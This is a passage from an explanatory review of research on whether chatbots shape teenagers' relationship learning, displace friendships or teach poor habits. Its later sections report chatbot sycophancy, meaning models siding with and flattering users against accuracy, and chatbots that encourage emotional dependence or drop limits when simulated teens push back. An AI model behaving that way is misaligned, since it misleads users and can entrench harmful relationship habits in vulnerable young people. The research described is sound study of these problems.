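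These changes make a sensitive period plausible, but they don't show how long it lasts or whether people can catch up afterwards. To establish that, researchers would have to compare the effects of similar experiences at different ages. Marabel‐Whitburn and colleagues, for example, measured friendships only in early adolescence, so they can't say whether friendships at 22 would have mattered just as much. McCrory and Chokhani cite a study by Amy Orben and colleagues, which found that girls were especially sensitive to social media at 11 to 13, boys at 14 to 15, and both at around 19. But the effects were small, and the study looked at sensitivity to social media rather than learning how to argue.

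There are also some signs that people keep learning well after their teens. In the Dutch data that Marabel‐Whitburn and colleagues used, the average rating of partner relationships rose from 5.78 out of 7 at age 19 or 20 to 6.21 at 25 or 26, and the Australian ratings rose too. This could be partly because bad relationships end. *The effects of continuities in parent and peer aggression* (2017) reports that experience of relational aggression (hurting people through their relationships, for instance by excluding them) with peers in adolescence predicted relational aggression between partners later. When the analysis accounted for whether the peer aggression had continued into young adulthood, the link remained only for men. For women, peer aggression in adolescence may therefore matter mainly when it continues.

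A teenager who misses a lot of practice will probably be behind their friends for a while, but there is much less support for the idea that they will stay behind.

### What people teach each other by mistake

Teenagers can learn bad habits from people in the same way as good ones. *Bawdy talk among adolescents can begin a cascade leading to unhealthy adult relationships* (ASU News, 2018) describes an example from Ha's research. The researchers filmed 16- and 17-year-olds talking with a friend of the same sex. In some pairs, one teenager said something crude about the opposite sex or boasted about breaking a rule, and the other laughed and joined in. Psychologists call this deviancy training, because the laughter rewards the remark and makes another one more likely.

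About twelve years later, the researchers filmed 230 of the participants with their romantic partners. Those who had engaged in more deviancy training were more coercive. Coercion included threats, contemptuous body language and remarks like "I hate you right now". *The family and peer origins of coercion within adult romantic relationships* (2018), the paper by Ha and colleagues that reported these results, also found that disruptive parenting at age 11 predicted antisocial behaviour and deviancy training, which then predicted coercion. Antisocial teenagers tended to make friends who enjoyed such talk, so the friends were probably not the only cause.

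Ha, Kim and colleagues (2016) had already studied sexual coercion in the larger group these adults came from, 998 children followed from age 11. According to ASU News, sexually coercive talk with a friend at 16 or 17 predicted acts of sexual coercion at 21 to 23, measured through arrest records and participants' own reports.

Dating partners can also train each other. Suppose a girl insults her boyfriend during an argument and he backs down. She has learned that insults work, and he has learned that giving in stops them, so both are more likely to do the same next time. In *Does Coercive Process Play a Role in Teen Dating Violence?*, Mitnick, Slep and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern among 209 couples aged 14 to 18 from the New York area. They filmed the couples discussing real disagreements and coded their behaviour every five seconds.

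Teenagers whose partners tended to back down when the teenagers became hostile were slightly more likely to have been violent or verbally aggressive in the past year. This tendency explained about 2% of the differences in aggression between teenagers, an estimate not statistically distinguishable from zero. Mitnick and colleagues measured backing down and aggression at about the same time, so the partners may have backed down because the teenagers had already been violent.

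Ha, Kim and McGill (2019), in *When conflict escalates into intimate partner violence*, found even less support for the coercive cycle. They filmed 91 American couples discussing conflict and jealousy, and later asked them about conflict and violence. Mutual coercion on film did not explain which conflicts escalated. Instead, couples who had more conflict at the start were quicker to stop being positive with each other on film, and this predicted more conflict and violence in the girls' later reports. They concluded that classic coercive dynamics may not apply to teenage relationships. Research on teenage couples is therefore much less settled than Ha implied with the example of a chatbot encouraging a controlling teenager.

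Friends can also do harm while supporting each other. Two girls may spend every evening going over why one of them was left out, what the others meant by it and whether it will happen again. Psychologists call this co-rumination and have linked it both to closer friendships and to more symptoms of depression and anxiety. It can keep a teenager thinking about a problem that a short conversation with the right person might settle.

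A fair test of chatbots would compare them with the people a teenager would otherwise talk to, who may include a friend who laughs at cruelty or one who helps them dwell on their problems. Some teenagers might even be better off with less practice with their current friends.

### Why a chatbot might differ from a friend or a magazine

Teenagers asked for advice about relationships long before chatbots existed. A girl who asks her mother, her best friend or a magazine what to do about a jealous boyfriend still has to talk to him, and he still reacts. She gets the advice after she feels something and before she responds, and good advice may improve her response. If a chatbot only gives her advice in the same way, there is no obvious reason she would learn less.

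Arizona State researchers fear that talking to a chatbot could replace talking to the person involved, in which case a teenager would learn less about handling relationships. Writing in a diary or complaining to a friend can have the same effect, but a chatbot is available at any hour and will keep discussing the same problem, so a teenager could use it to avoid many more conversations.

A chatbot can also write a teenager's messages. One of the young people Lee works with called AI a "mask machine" because his peers pass their texts, direct messages and emails through it. If a boy sends his girlfriend an apology that ChatGPT wrote and she forgives him, he learns that ChatGPT's wording worked, but he hasn't had to work out what hurt her or how to say so. A magazine could never write his messages for him, and a friend who helped with one difficult message probably wouldn't agree to write all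 of them.

Asking a friend for advice is also practice at handling relationships. Elle Liemandt, a 17-year-old who created a relationship-advice app, told the Center for the Developing Adolescent that opening up to an AI doesn't teach someone to open up to a person, who might think differently of them afterwards. A friend may also be busy, disagree, or want to talk about their own problems. This seems right, but magazines never offered such practice either, and their readers could still get it elsewhere. Losing this practice would matter only for teenagers who did a large share of their confiding in a chatbot. That is probably uncommon at present, since few children would go to a chatbot first with a personal problem.

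The most worrying difference may be in how a teenager interprets the other person's reaction. If the girl follows bad advice and accuses her boyfriend of something he didn't do, hearing that he is hurt would normally give her a reason to reconsider. But if she describes his reaction to a chatbot and it tells her that his anger proves her right, she may learn nothing from the quarrel, or learn the wrong thing. Loyal friends do this too, but a friend may have been at the party, like the boyfriend or remember that she made the same accusation last month. The chatbot usually has only her account. It would do more damage than her friends only if it took her side more readily than they do, or if she consulted it much more often.

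## Do chatbots take the place of other people?

Chatbots probably don't take the place of other people for most teenagers, although no published study seems to have measured this directly. Teenagers who often use AI are lonelier than those who rarely do. But the stronger studies, nearly all of adults, support the idea that loneliness leads people to chatbots better than the idea that chatbots make people lonely. Some heavy users may well see less of their friends because of a chatbot, but nobody yet knows how many.

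### Three explanations

People argued about whether the internet replaces friendship long before chatbots could hold a conversation, and researchers have applied three explanations from that debate to chatbots.

The displacement explanation is that the time and attention a teenager gives to a chatbot can't also go to other people. Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, includes mental energy as well as time. A boy who has just talked to ChatGPT about a quarrel may not feel like discussing it again with his brother. If the displacement explanation is right, teenagers who start using a chatbot more should then talk to people less and become lonelier, and those who stop should regain some of the lost contact.

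Social compensation reverses the order. In this account, people turn to technology to make up for missing or poor relationships, so loneliness should come first and heavier chatbot use should follow. It doesn't predict whether the chatbot then helps. Xiao notes that most of the evidence for compensation comes from older media such as instant messaging, often among adolescents. That evidence may not apply well to chatbots, because a shy teenager who used instant messaging was writing to a person, who could become a friend.

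Under the enhancement explanation, people who already have good relationships gain the most. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, suggests how this could work with chatbots. A student with supportive friends can use a chatbot to calm down and work out what to say, then say it to somebody, while a student without such friends may get equally good advice but have nobody to try it on. The same amount of use should therefore reduce loneliness among well-connected people and do little for isolated ones.

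A chatbot can make up for a teenager's lack of friends and later keep the same teenager from making them. A girl who moves to a new school might start talking to a chatbot because she knows nobody there, and six months later turn down an invitation because she is used to spending her evenings with it. Researchers therefore need to know the order of events for each teenager.

### Why frequent AI users are lonelier

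In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, 54% of those who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time. The share was 47% among weekly users, 44% among monthly users and 33% among children who used AI less than once a month or never.

Displacement would explain this gap if the daily users had given up time with friends. Compensation would explain it if lonely children had more reason to use AI in the first place. The group sizes imply that about 29% of the lonely children used AI daily, compared with about 20% of the others. Presenting the same answers this way can make compensation sound like the obvious explanation. Common Sense Media offered both explanations and didn't choose between them.

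Enhancement explains the gap less easily, because if sociable children used AI the most and gained the most from it, frequent users would be less lonely than everyone else. Enhancement could still produce the gap if sociable children benefited from occasional use, such as asking how to word an invitation, while lonely children used AI every day and got little from it.

The gap may also have little to do with AI conversations. The survey counted every kind of AI, and the most common uses were entertainment and schoolwork. A child who gets help with fractions every evening is a daily user, but has probably given up very little time with friends. Age could also contribute, since 29% of teenagers used AI daily, compared with 17% of 9- to 12-year-olds. Trouble at school could both make children lonely and lead them to use AI more. Among children who found it hard to concentrate on assignments,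 56% used AI for schoolwork every week, compared with 45% of the others.

The answers about personal conversations are more informative and look more like compensation. Among AI users who felt lonely at least sometimes, 45% had discussed their feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. The gap was similar between children who found it very or pretty hard to make friends (48%) and those who didn't find it hard at all (31%). Difficulty making friends often goes back years, so in many cases it probably came before the chatbot. Friend-like chatbots also seem to appeal most to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents, according to *I am here for you* (2025).

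Even so, few lonely children would turn to AI before anyone else. Among those who often felt lonely, 14% would go to a chatbot first with a personal problem, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely.

In the Gallup survey of 15- to 22-year-olds, the third of respondents who had used AI as a companion were also lonelier than the rest, but the researchers said they couldn't tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. Gault reports that about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friend had used an AI companion, nearly 80% of companion users would still have had one. Most of them therefore can't have replaced all their friends with AI, although they could be seeing those friends less.

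Six in ten of the same respondents often or always scrolled through online content when they felt lonely. A chatbot can only replace what a teenager would otherwise be doing, so if a lonely boy talks to Character.AI for an hour that he would have spent on TikTok, he hasn't lost any time with people.

### Having friends without being able to confide in them

Lonely teenagers may lack something that a count of their friends doesn't show. Alison Lee's organisation, the Rithm Project, asked young people how many friends they had and how many adults they could turn to for help. It also asked whether they could "be real" with the people around them, whether they knew how to ask for help and whether they felt like a burden when they asked. Other questions covered what Lee called problematic AI use, which included turning to AI before people when upset, feeling an urge to use it more and more, and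 being emotionally attached to it.

Feeling unable to be open with people was the strongest predictor of problems, Lee told the panel that the Center for the Developing Adolescent recorded in March. The number of connections mattered less, although Lee's team had expected the most isolated young people to have the most problems. A girl with ten friends whom she never tells anything important may therefore be more likely to depend on a chatbot than a girl with two close friends. The first girl would still be using the chatbot to compensate for something she lacks, in this case someone to confide in.

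Lee gave no figures, so it's hard to know how much better one predictor was than the other. The questions also overlap. A teenager who feels she can't ask people for help is almost bound to say that she turns to AI before people. Feeling like a burden is also common in depression, and depression might lead to heavy AI use for other reasons.

Spark and Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer*, an account of the Rithm Project's research, warns that the data are only correlational. It also reports that the young people who didn't use AI had the lowest socioeconomic status, and that those from low-income households used AI less and were more socially vulnerable. Some of the most vulnerable teenagers are apparently not using AI to compensate for what their relationships lack, perhaps because they have less access to it.

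### What teenagers write about it

Teenagers' own descriptions include examples of both compensation and displacement. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (Zhu, 2026) covers 11,083 posts about AI from a Reddit community for teenagers. One poster used Character.AI because they had "no one else to talk to". Another had people around but kept things from them while confiding in AI, and asked, "Why does a robot understand me more than my friends and family?" A third repeatedly went to ChatGPT and Gemini for emotional support and felt appreciated, but eventually decided that using them was like "talking to a mirror".

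Only the second of these sounds like displacement, and even that may not be, because the teenager might have kept the same things secret before chatbots existed. Berkane and colleagues quote a simpler case, a poster who used Character.AI only because they had no friends to role-play with.

In many other posts, AI was part of ordinary social life. One teenager followed a chatbot's advice during an awkward moment on a date, then came back to warn others against doing the same. Everyday and social uses like this made up 36.8% of the posts that Zhu could classify, the largest of eight themes. As the number of posts about AI grew, the odds that a given post was about companionship fell by about 13% a year. Teenagers may have found newer things to discuss, such as whether pictures are real, so this fall doesn't necessarily mean that fewer of them have AI companions.

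*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a study from Drexel University in Philadelphia, looked specifically for problems. The researchers started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and ended with quotations from 3,930 posts that a language model had judged likely to come from 13- to 17-year-olds. Posters described comfort, recognition and the chance to rehearse relationships, but also becoming dependent, using AI instead of people, and neglecting school and friends. Those who knew the AI was artificial could still feel guilt, or grief when a service changed or shut down.

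These posts can't show how often AI replaces people, because the researchers' method favoured posts about that. Their search gave extra points to posts that mentioned attachment together with social problems, and they told the model to prioritise passages about dependence, loneliness and the replacement of human support. A teenager who chats to an AI character for twenty minutes and then goes to football practice has little reason to post about it, and the search would probably have missed such a post. The researchers also didn't verify anyone's age.

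The posts are better evidence that some teenagers notice the problem themselves. Drexel University (2026) reported in April that teenagers in a study by its researchers worried their attachments to companion chatbots were becoming unhealthy and affecting their lives offline.

### Which comes first in adults

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (*Psychological Science*, 2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. The participants were 40 years old on average, and 979 completed all four surveys, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. Social use included seeking conversation, companionship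 or advice on life decisions.

The results depend on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt, isolation and chatbot use each seemed to increase the other. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated at the following survey. When the researchers used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still later used chatbots more, but greater chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

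The apparent harm might be a fluke, since one bad day can change the answer to a single question. A broader measure is steadier, but for that reason it may also be slow to pick up a real change within four months. Both measures could also be right, because someone can start to feel cut off from people without having lost any friends. Folk and Dunn called their analyses exploratory and urged caution. On both measures, loneliness came before heavier use, as compensation predicts.

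Another of their results doesn't fit compensation well, though. People who had been through a break-up felt less connected four months later, but they didn't use chatbots more. If people used chatbots to make up for missing company, one would expect them to do so after losing a partner. Perhaps they turned to friends, or perhaps too few people in the sample broke up for the study to detect an increase.

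Teenagers may also respond to loneliness differently from 40-year-olds. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (Greenwood and Shang, 2026) surveyed 361 adults in two age groups. Lonelier people were more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than humans among those aged 18 to 24, but not among those aged 48 to 54. The difference between the age groups was only marginally significant, but if it's real and extends to younger ages, studies of middle-aged adults will understate how strongly loneliness draws teenagers to chatbots.

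Among people who use companion chatbots, loneliness may depend less on how much they use them than on who they are. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users and found that use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use were among the factors that helped explain who was lonely. The survey left out non-users, so it can't show whether using a companion chatbot at all affects loneliness.

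### Whether users see less of other people

Loneliness is only an indirect sign that chatbots are taking the place of other people. A more direct test is whether people who use chatbots more spend less time with others.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closest to doing this. The researchers surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, with an average age of 30, and 439 of them again about a year later. Participants who engaged more with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers concluded that heavier users were worse off mainly because chatbots displaced time with other people.

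The links were weak. Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense than average spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation less time with people was associated with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a very small loss of well-being through less time with people, about 0.02 standard deviations. People who had engaged more with chatbots at the first survey didn't have significantly lower well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for their earlier well-being and their current use.

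A bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether participants had cut down on seeing friends since they started using chatbots more or had never seen much of them. Although the study followed people over time, it is effectively cross-sectional on this question. Also, 63% of the original participants dropped out, mostly because they had left the website used for recruitment, and the heaviest users were among the least likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully recover the missing answers.

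Their study suggests that chatbot use can become more personal with time. People who used Character.AI intensively at the start were using it more for companionship a year later, even after allowing for how much they already did so. Of the 331 who still used chatbots, 217 described their relationship with them in terms of companionship, up from 173 at the start. A teenager who starts out playing a fantasy game with a character might also come to use it for companionship, so asking only why people began using a chatbot could miss displacement that develops later.

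Xiao asked 843 Chinese companion users aged 18 to 29 whether chatbots had taken the place of other people in their lives. They rated how far they agreed with several statements, for example that chatting with AI a lot had led them to make fewer plans to see people face to face. Heavier users tended to agree more with these statements (a correlation of 0.44), and people who agreed more were lonelier.

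But Xiao also asked how often participants met friends or family in person each week, and their answers had a correlation of only −0.11 with companion use. Heavy users were considerably more likely to believe that AI had replaced some of their social life, but they reported only slightly fewer meetings. Some may have cut meetings short or dropped the more enjoyable ones, which a weekly count would miss. The statements also mention chatting with AI often, so people who chat often are more likely to agree with them whatever has happened to their social lives. The gap between the two correlations is a good reason not to rely on teenagers' own judgements of whether AI has displaced other people.

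Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of nearly 2,000 people who used Replika, an AI companion. The researchers compared these users' Reddit posts from the year before they first mentioned Replika with their posts from the year after, and with posts from comparison groups of similar people. Replika users came to write more about their relationships. Their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups.

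The comparison with similar people makes this study stronger than an ordinary before-and-after study. Its weakness is that people may start using an AI companion just when their lives get worse. The researchers also interviewed 18 users, many of whom had turned to AI companions during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. If a man's wife leaves him in March and he downloads Replika in April, his posts will probably be sadder over the following year whether or not Replika harms him. Someone who resembled him until February is a poor comparison unless their marriage has also ended.

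Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, said that AI companions make human relationships seem more demanding by comparison and that over time "people stop reaching out". The language of Reddit posts can't establish this because it doesn't show how often someone calls a friend. But some interviewees described using the chatbot to practise difficult conversations before having them with people, such as a supervisor at work.

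### Who gains and who doesn't

Hu's study is the best test of enhancement so far, and its participants were probably closer in age to teenagers than those in most other studies. Hu surveyed students at four Chinese vocational colleges three times, about eight weeks apart, and matched the answers of 1,200 who completed all three surveys. The main question was how much support students felt they got from chatbots, rather than how much they used them.

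Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. This link held mainly for students who had started the term with plenty of support from family and friends, and it was not significant for those with little. The pattern fits enhancement and weakens the case for compensation, because the students who most needed a substitute for people didn't seem to benefit from chatbot support.

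The study also found a possible sign that chatbots were taking the place of people. Students who felt more supported by chatbots became more anxious about dealing with people by the next survey, and more anxious students then became lonelier. A student who keeps confiding in a chatbot may get out of practice with people and find them more frightening. But Hu didn't measure how much time students spent with others, and warns against treating the anxiety as proof that AI had replaced anyone. Another possible explanation is that students who expected a socially difficult term were already relying on chatbots before their anxiety rose.

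Hu recruited whole classes but had no record of who was in which class. Classmates share teachers, timetables and social upheavals, so their answers are less independent than the statistical methods require, and some of the results may be less certain than they look.

### What happens when researchers assign a chatbot by chance

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Participants completed four surveys and gave interviews on the first and last days. By the end, the chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships.

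Because people were randomly assigned to use the chatbot, earlier loneliness can't explain this result, as it could in all the studies above. The result is evidence against large, rapid displacement, but weaker evidence against small or slow effects. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of around 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is far larger than the links Zhang and colleagues found. Ten minutes a day also leaves plenty of time for friends, so the result may not apply to a teenager who talks to a character until two in the morning.

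Participants who saw the chatbot as more human tended to report that it had affected their relationships with family and friends more. People with a stronger wish for social connection were more likely to see it that way, but loneliness made no such difference. Participants weren't randomly assigned to see the chatbot as human, so this part of the study has the same weakness as a survey. People who think of Replika as a person may also be more inclined to believe that it has changed their lives.

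The chatbot wasn't especially hard to give up, either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that when the researchers followed up four weeks after the trial, the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes a longer randomised experiment, lasting several weeks and covering a range of chatbot uses, with more mixed results. Some people got short-term relief or companionship, but heavy or emotionally expressive use went with more loneliness and emotional reliance. People generally decide for themselves how much to use a chatbot, even in an experiment, so the heavy users may have been lonelier to begin with. Yutong Zhang, the first author of the Character.AI study, calls AI companionship a "social snack" in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable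 Users, Stanford Study Finds*, an article about an earlier study of companion users. Zhang thinks it eases loneliness for a while but doesn't provide what a person needs in the long run.

### Why there is so little research on teenagers

None of the follow-up studies or experiments above set out to examine people under 18. As of December 2026, no published longitudinal or randomised study appears to have tested whether chatbots reduce the time under-18s spend with other people. The closest is the longitudinal work mentioned earlier, which found that adolescents' depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, but it does not show whether those teenagers then saw less of their friends.

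The University of North Carolina team behind the SPARK review looked for every peer-reviewed study of adolescents' AI use from 2020 to 2025 and found only 82, so the small share on mental health mentioned earlier amounts to roughly a dozen studies at most. Hopelab, which commissioned the review, reports that none of the 82 examined AI's effects on the developing brain. The team also surveyed 100 researchers and professionals and interviewed 15 experts. Researchers were using different definitions and measures, so even the few existing results are hard to combine. One researcher described their own work as "already outdated and still under review".

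More studies may not help if they repeat old mistakes. *From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) argues that flawed research led people to misunderstand the harms of social media. It calls for researchers to identify the recurring weaknesses in that work before a wave of similar studies about AI arrives, and to build up evidence in careful, collaborative steps. At the March panel, Nick Allen said that after 15 or 20 years of social media, researchers still don't have good answers about its effect on young people's mental health, although the public has largely decided that it's harmful and Australia has restricted it for under-16s.

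The same thing seems to be starting to happen with AI. "AI use" in a survey can mean a search summary or a virtual girlfriend, much as "screen time" could mean a video call with a grandmother or four hours of looking at strangers' holiday pictures. Most studies rely on what people remember about their own use. Headlines also tend to leave out the uncertainty. Hedrih, for instance, writes in the title of an article about Folk and Dunn's study that chatbots "may exacerbate" loneliness, which is fair but omits that the effect disappeared with the other measure.

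### What Ha's study could settle

Thao Ha's team is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for the 18-month study described earlier, with funding from the American National Institute of Mental Health. ASU News reports that the teenagers will share phone data so the researchers can observe digital interactions as they happen. The study covers digital technology in general, and its outcomes include relationships, mental health and school achievement.

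Phone data would solve one of the main problems with existing research, because teenagers wouldn't have to remember how long they spent on Character.AI last month. The data would also let the researchers compare each teenager with themselves over time. Suppose a boy usually messages his girlfriend every evening. If he starts using a chatbot more and then messages her less, that would be evidence of displacement. If he messages her less first and then uses the chatbot more, compensation is more likely. If he asks a chatbot for advice and then messages her more, the chatbot may be helping the relationship.

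Including both partners in the study also helps, because a girlfriend can report whether her boyfriend has become more distant, which he might not notice or admit. Judging by the Dutch teenagers whom Ha filmed, many of the couples will probably break up within 18 months. The researchers may therefore also see whether teenagers turn to chatbots after losing a partner, which the adults in Folk and Dunn's study apparently didn't do.

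How much of this is possible depends on what the phones record. Ha said in March that researchers could observe how teenagers negotiate boundaries and love with an AI "if we get that data". Phones also don't record most of what happens in person. A couple who stopped messaging because they now walk home together every day would seem to be drifting apart, unless the researchers asked them about it.

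The choice of participants limits the study more seriously. Everyone in it has, or has recently had, a romantic partner who is willing to take part. That makes the group good for studying displacement, because a chatbot could take the partner's place. But it leaves out most of the teenagers who might use chatbots to compensate for a lack of relationships, such as a 15-year-old with no friends who talks to a chatbot every night. Teenagers willing to share their phone data may also be less secretive than others about how they use AI.

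The teenagers will still choose when to use a chatbot. A bad quarrel could make the boy both avoid his girlfriend and open ChatGPT, so avoidance and chatbot use would rise and fall together even though neither caused the other. Detailed data on timing makes this easier to spot but can't rule it out.

A randomised trial could deal with that problem without giving a chatbot to anyone who didn't already have one. Researchers could take teenagers who regularly confide in AI, ask a randomly chosen group to stop for a month, and compare how often the two groups talk to friends and family. This should be feasible with most teenagers. In the Common Sense Media survey, 80% of children who used AI said a month without it would be not too hard or not hard at all. But 42% of daily users said it would be hard, and the answer matters most for them. If many of them refused or gave up early, the results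 would mainly describe teenagers who didn't rely on chatbots much.

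## Do agreeable chatbots teach poor relationship habits?

They might, but nobody has shown it yet. Chatbots tend to side with their users. Adults who discuss a quarrel with an agreeable chatbot come away more certain that they were right than adults whose chatbot criticises them. In one experiment, three weeks of conversations with an agreeable chatbot left adults slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people. But these experiments studied adults, and none followed people long enough to find out whether their relationships got worse.

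The Arizona State researchers' worry about maladaptive relational learning is justified only if four things are true, and the evidence for each is weaker than for the one before. Chatbots have to agree too readily, their agreement has to change how a user sees a particular dispute, repeated agreement has to change what the user expects of people in general, and those expectations have to damage later relationships.

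### Why chatbots agree so readily

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. One cause is that a chatbot usually gets only the user's side of the story, and the user may have left out, or never noticed, whatever would count against them.

Training probably makes this worse. Developers usually ask people to rate or compare a language model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind that people prefer. But people like to hear that they are right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that participants rated agreeable replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones and were 13% more willing to come back for advice. A developer who trains a model on such ratings could therefore make it more agreeable without meaning to. Cheng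 and colleagues think this has probably already happened, though they didn't train a model to check.

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used software to search a sample of a million conversations from March and April and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. Sometimes Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to. This is worrying because teenagers ask chatbots whether eye contact means a classmate likes them.

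Anthropic found that users objected to Claude's answers in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% of other conversations. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with objections and 9% of those without. But the extra objections explain very little of the higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. Six more conversations with objections in every hundred, each nine percentage points more likely to be sycophantic, would raise the overall rate by only about half a point. It may matter more that Claude hears only one side of the story, or that relationship questions rarely have a fact to check the answer against.

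### An invented quarrel and two replies

Suppose Maya, a 16-year-old, tells a chatbot that her boyfriend Leo went out with his friends without telling her. She messaged him twelve times and he switched off his phone. The next day he told her she was "too much". She wants to know whether she was wrong to be angry.

An agreeable chatbot might tell her that anyone would be angry, that a boyfriend who cared would have answered, and that she has nothing to apologise for. Another might say that being ignored hurts, then ask what Leo would say about the evening and how he might have felt when he saw twelve messages.

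After the first reply, Maya will probably wait for Leo to apologise. If he doesn't, she can treat his silence as more proof that he doesn't care. She still doesn't know how the messages felt to him, and the chatbot has rewarded her for telling a story that leaves this out. If this happens after every quarrel, she may come to expect that people who care about her will agree with her.

After the second reply, Maya may still decide that she was right, but she has practised imagining Leo's side. She also has a question to ask him, and she will learn more from his answer than from either chatbot.

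Asking about the other person isn't always kinder or wiser, though. If Leo often disappears and then blames Maya for minding, a chatbot that keeps directing her attention to his feelings could teach her to put up with bad treatment. A chatbot that knows about only one evening can't tell whether Leo does this often, so it has good reason to ask more questions before it supports or criticises her.

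### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of these cases.

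The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case from the study in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

The researchers left out posts whose writers had behaved well, so the 51% doesn't mean that chatbots are wrong about half of all quarrels. They also used 3,027 more ordinary requests for advice. People endorsed what the user had done or planned in 39% of these cases, and the models' rate was "48% higher". The paper's charts suggest that this means 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. However, the researchers counted only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action, which for a typical model meant 885 replies,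 or about three in ten. So a chatbot that usually avoids taking a position but agrees whenever it does take one would look extremely sycophantic.

These models are now old, and tests of newer ones don't all agree. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (August 2026) covers 17 models and 12 areas of everyday advice. The researchers repeatedly asked each model neutral questions to find its usual answer, then used that answer as the baseline for detecting sycophancy. Rates of sycophancy ranged from 5% to 56%, and more capable models were less sycophantic. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model gave more reasons for the user's position than against it, with no significant change since 2024. These findings could both be right, since a model can stick to its own opinion and still give more of the reasons that support the user.

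Developers can train models to agree less. To train Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic created artificial relationship conversations based on the ways users had pushed back. It then had the model continue real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic had also changed other things about the model, so it couldn't say how much of the improvement came from this training.

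Training chatbots to agree less can make them too critical. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes another training method and reports how often models were over-critical as well as how often they were sycophantic, to show the trade-off. An over-critical chatbot might find fault with a teenager whose boyfriend really is treating her badly.

Developers may also hesitate to make a popular product less pleasant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 adults try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to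 say it gave the most useful advice.

### What happens when the user is a teenager

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations, in which a language model played a teenager aged 13 to 17. Twelve clinicians helped write the scenarios and scoring rules. The rules covered whether a chatbot encouraged emotional dependence, but not whether it took the teenager's side in a quarrel.

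Without special instructions, the chatbots failed on emotional dependence in 54% of the relevant cases. The rate fell to 15% when the researchers added instructions that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to put safety first, avoid emotional dependence and encourage support from trusted people. Even with these instructions, the chatbots fully met the standard in only about 18% of cases, up from about 4%, and received a partial pass in another 67%. The standard was strict, because a chatbot failed a scenario if it failed in any version of it.

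The chatbots' responses also depended on how the simulated teenager behaved. When the teenager turned down a suggestion to get help from someone else, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the special instructions, but by 1.6 points with them. When a chatbot set a limit and the teenager pushed back, the chance of the chatbot offering a mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 points without the instructions and 9.9 points with them.

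A chatbot that gives in like this could teach teenagers that pressure works, as well as make them overconfident. When it drops a limit because a teenager pleads or gets upset, it rewards the pressure, as a partner does by backing down in a coercive cycle. Nobody seems to have tested whether teenagers then try the same thing on people, and simulated teenagers can't be used to find out because they don't learn from the exchange.

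### What one agreeable conversation does

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The participants' average age was 38, and nothing in the paper suggests that any were under 18.

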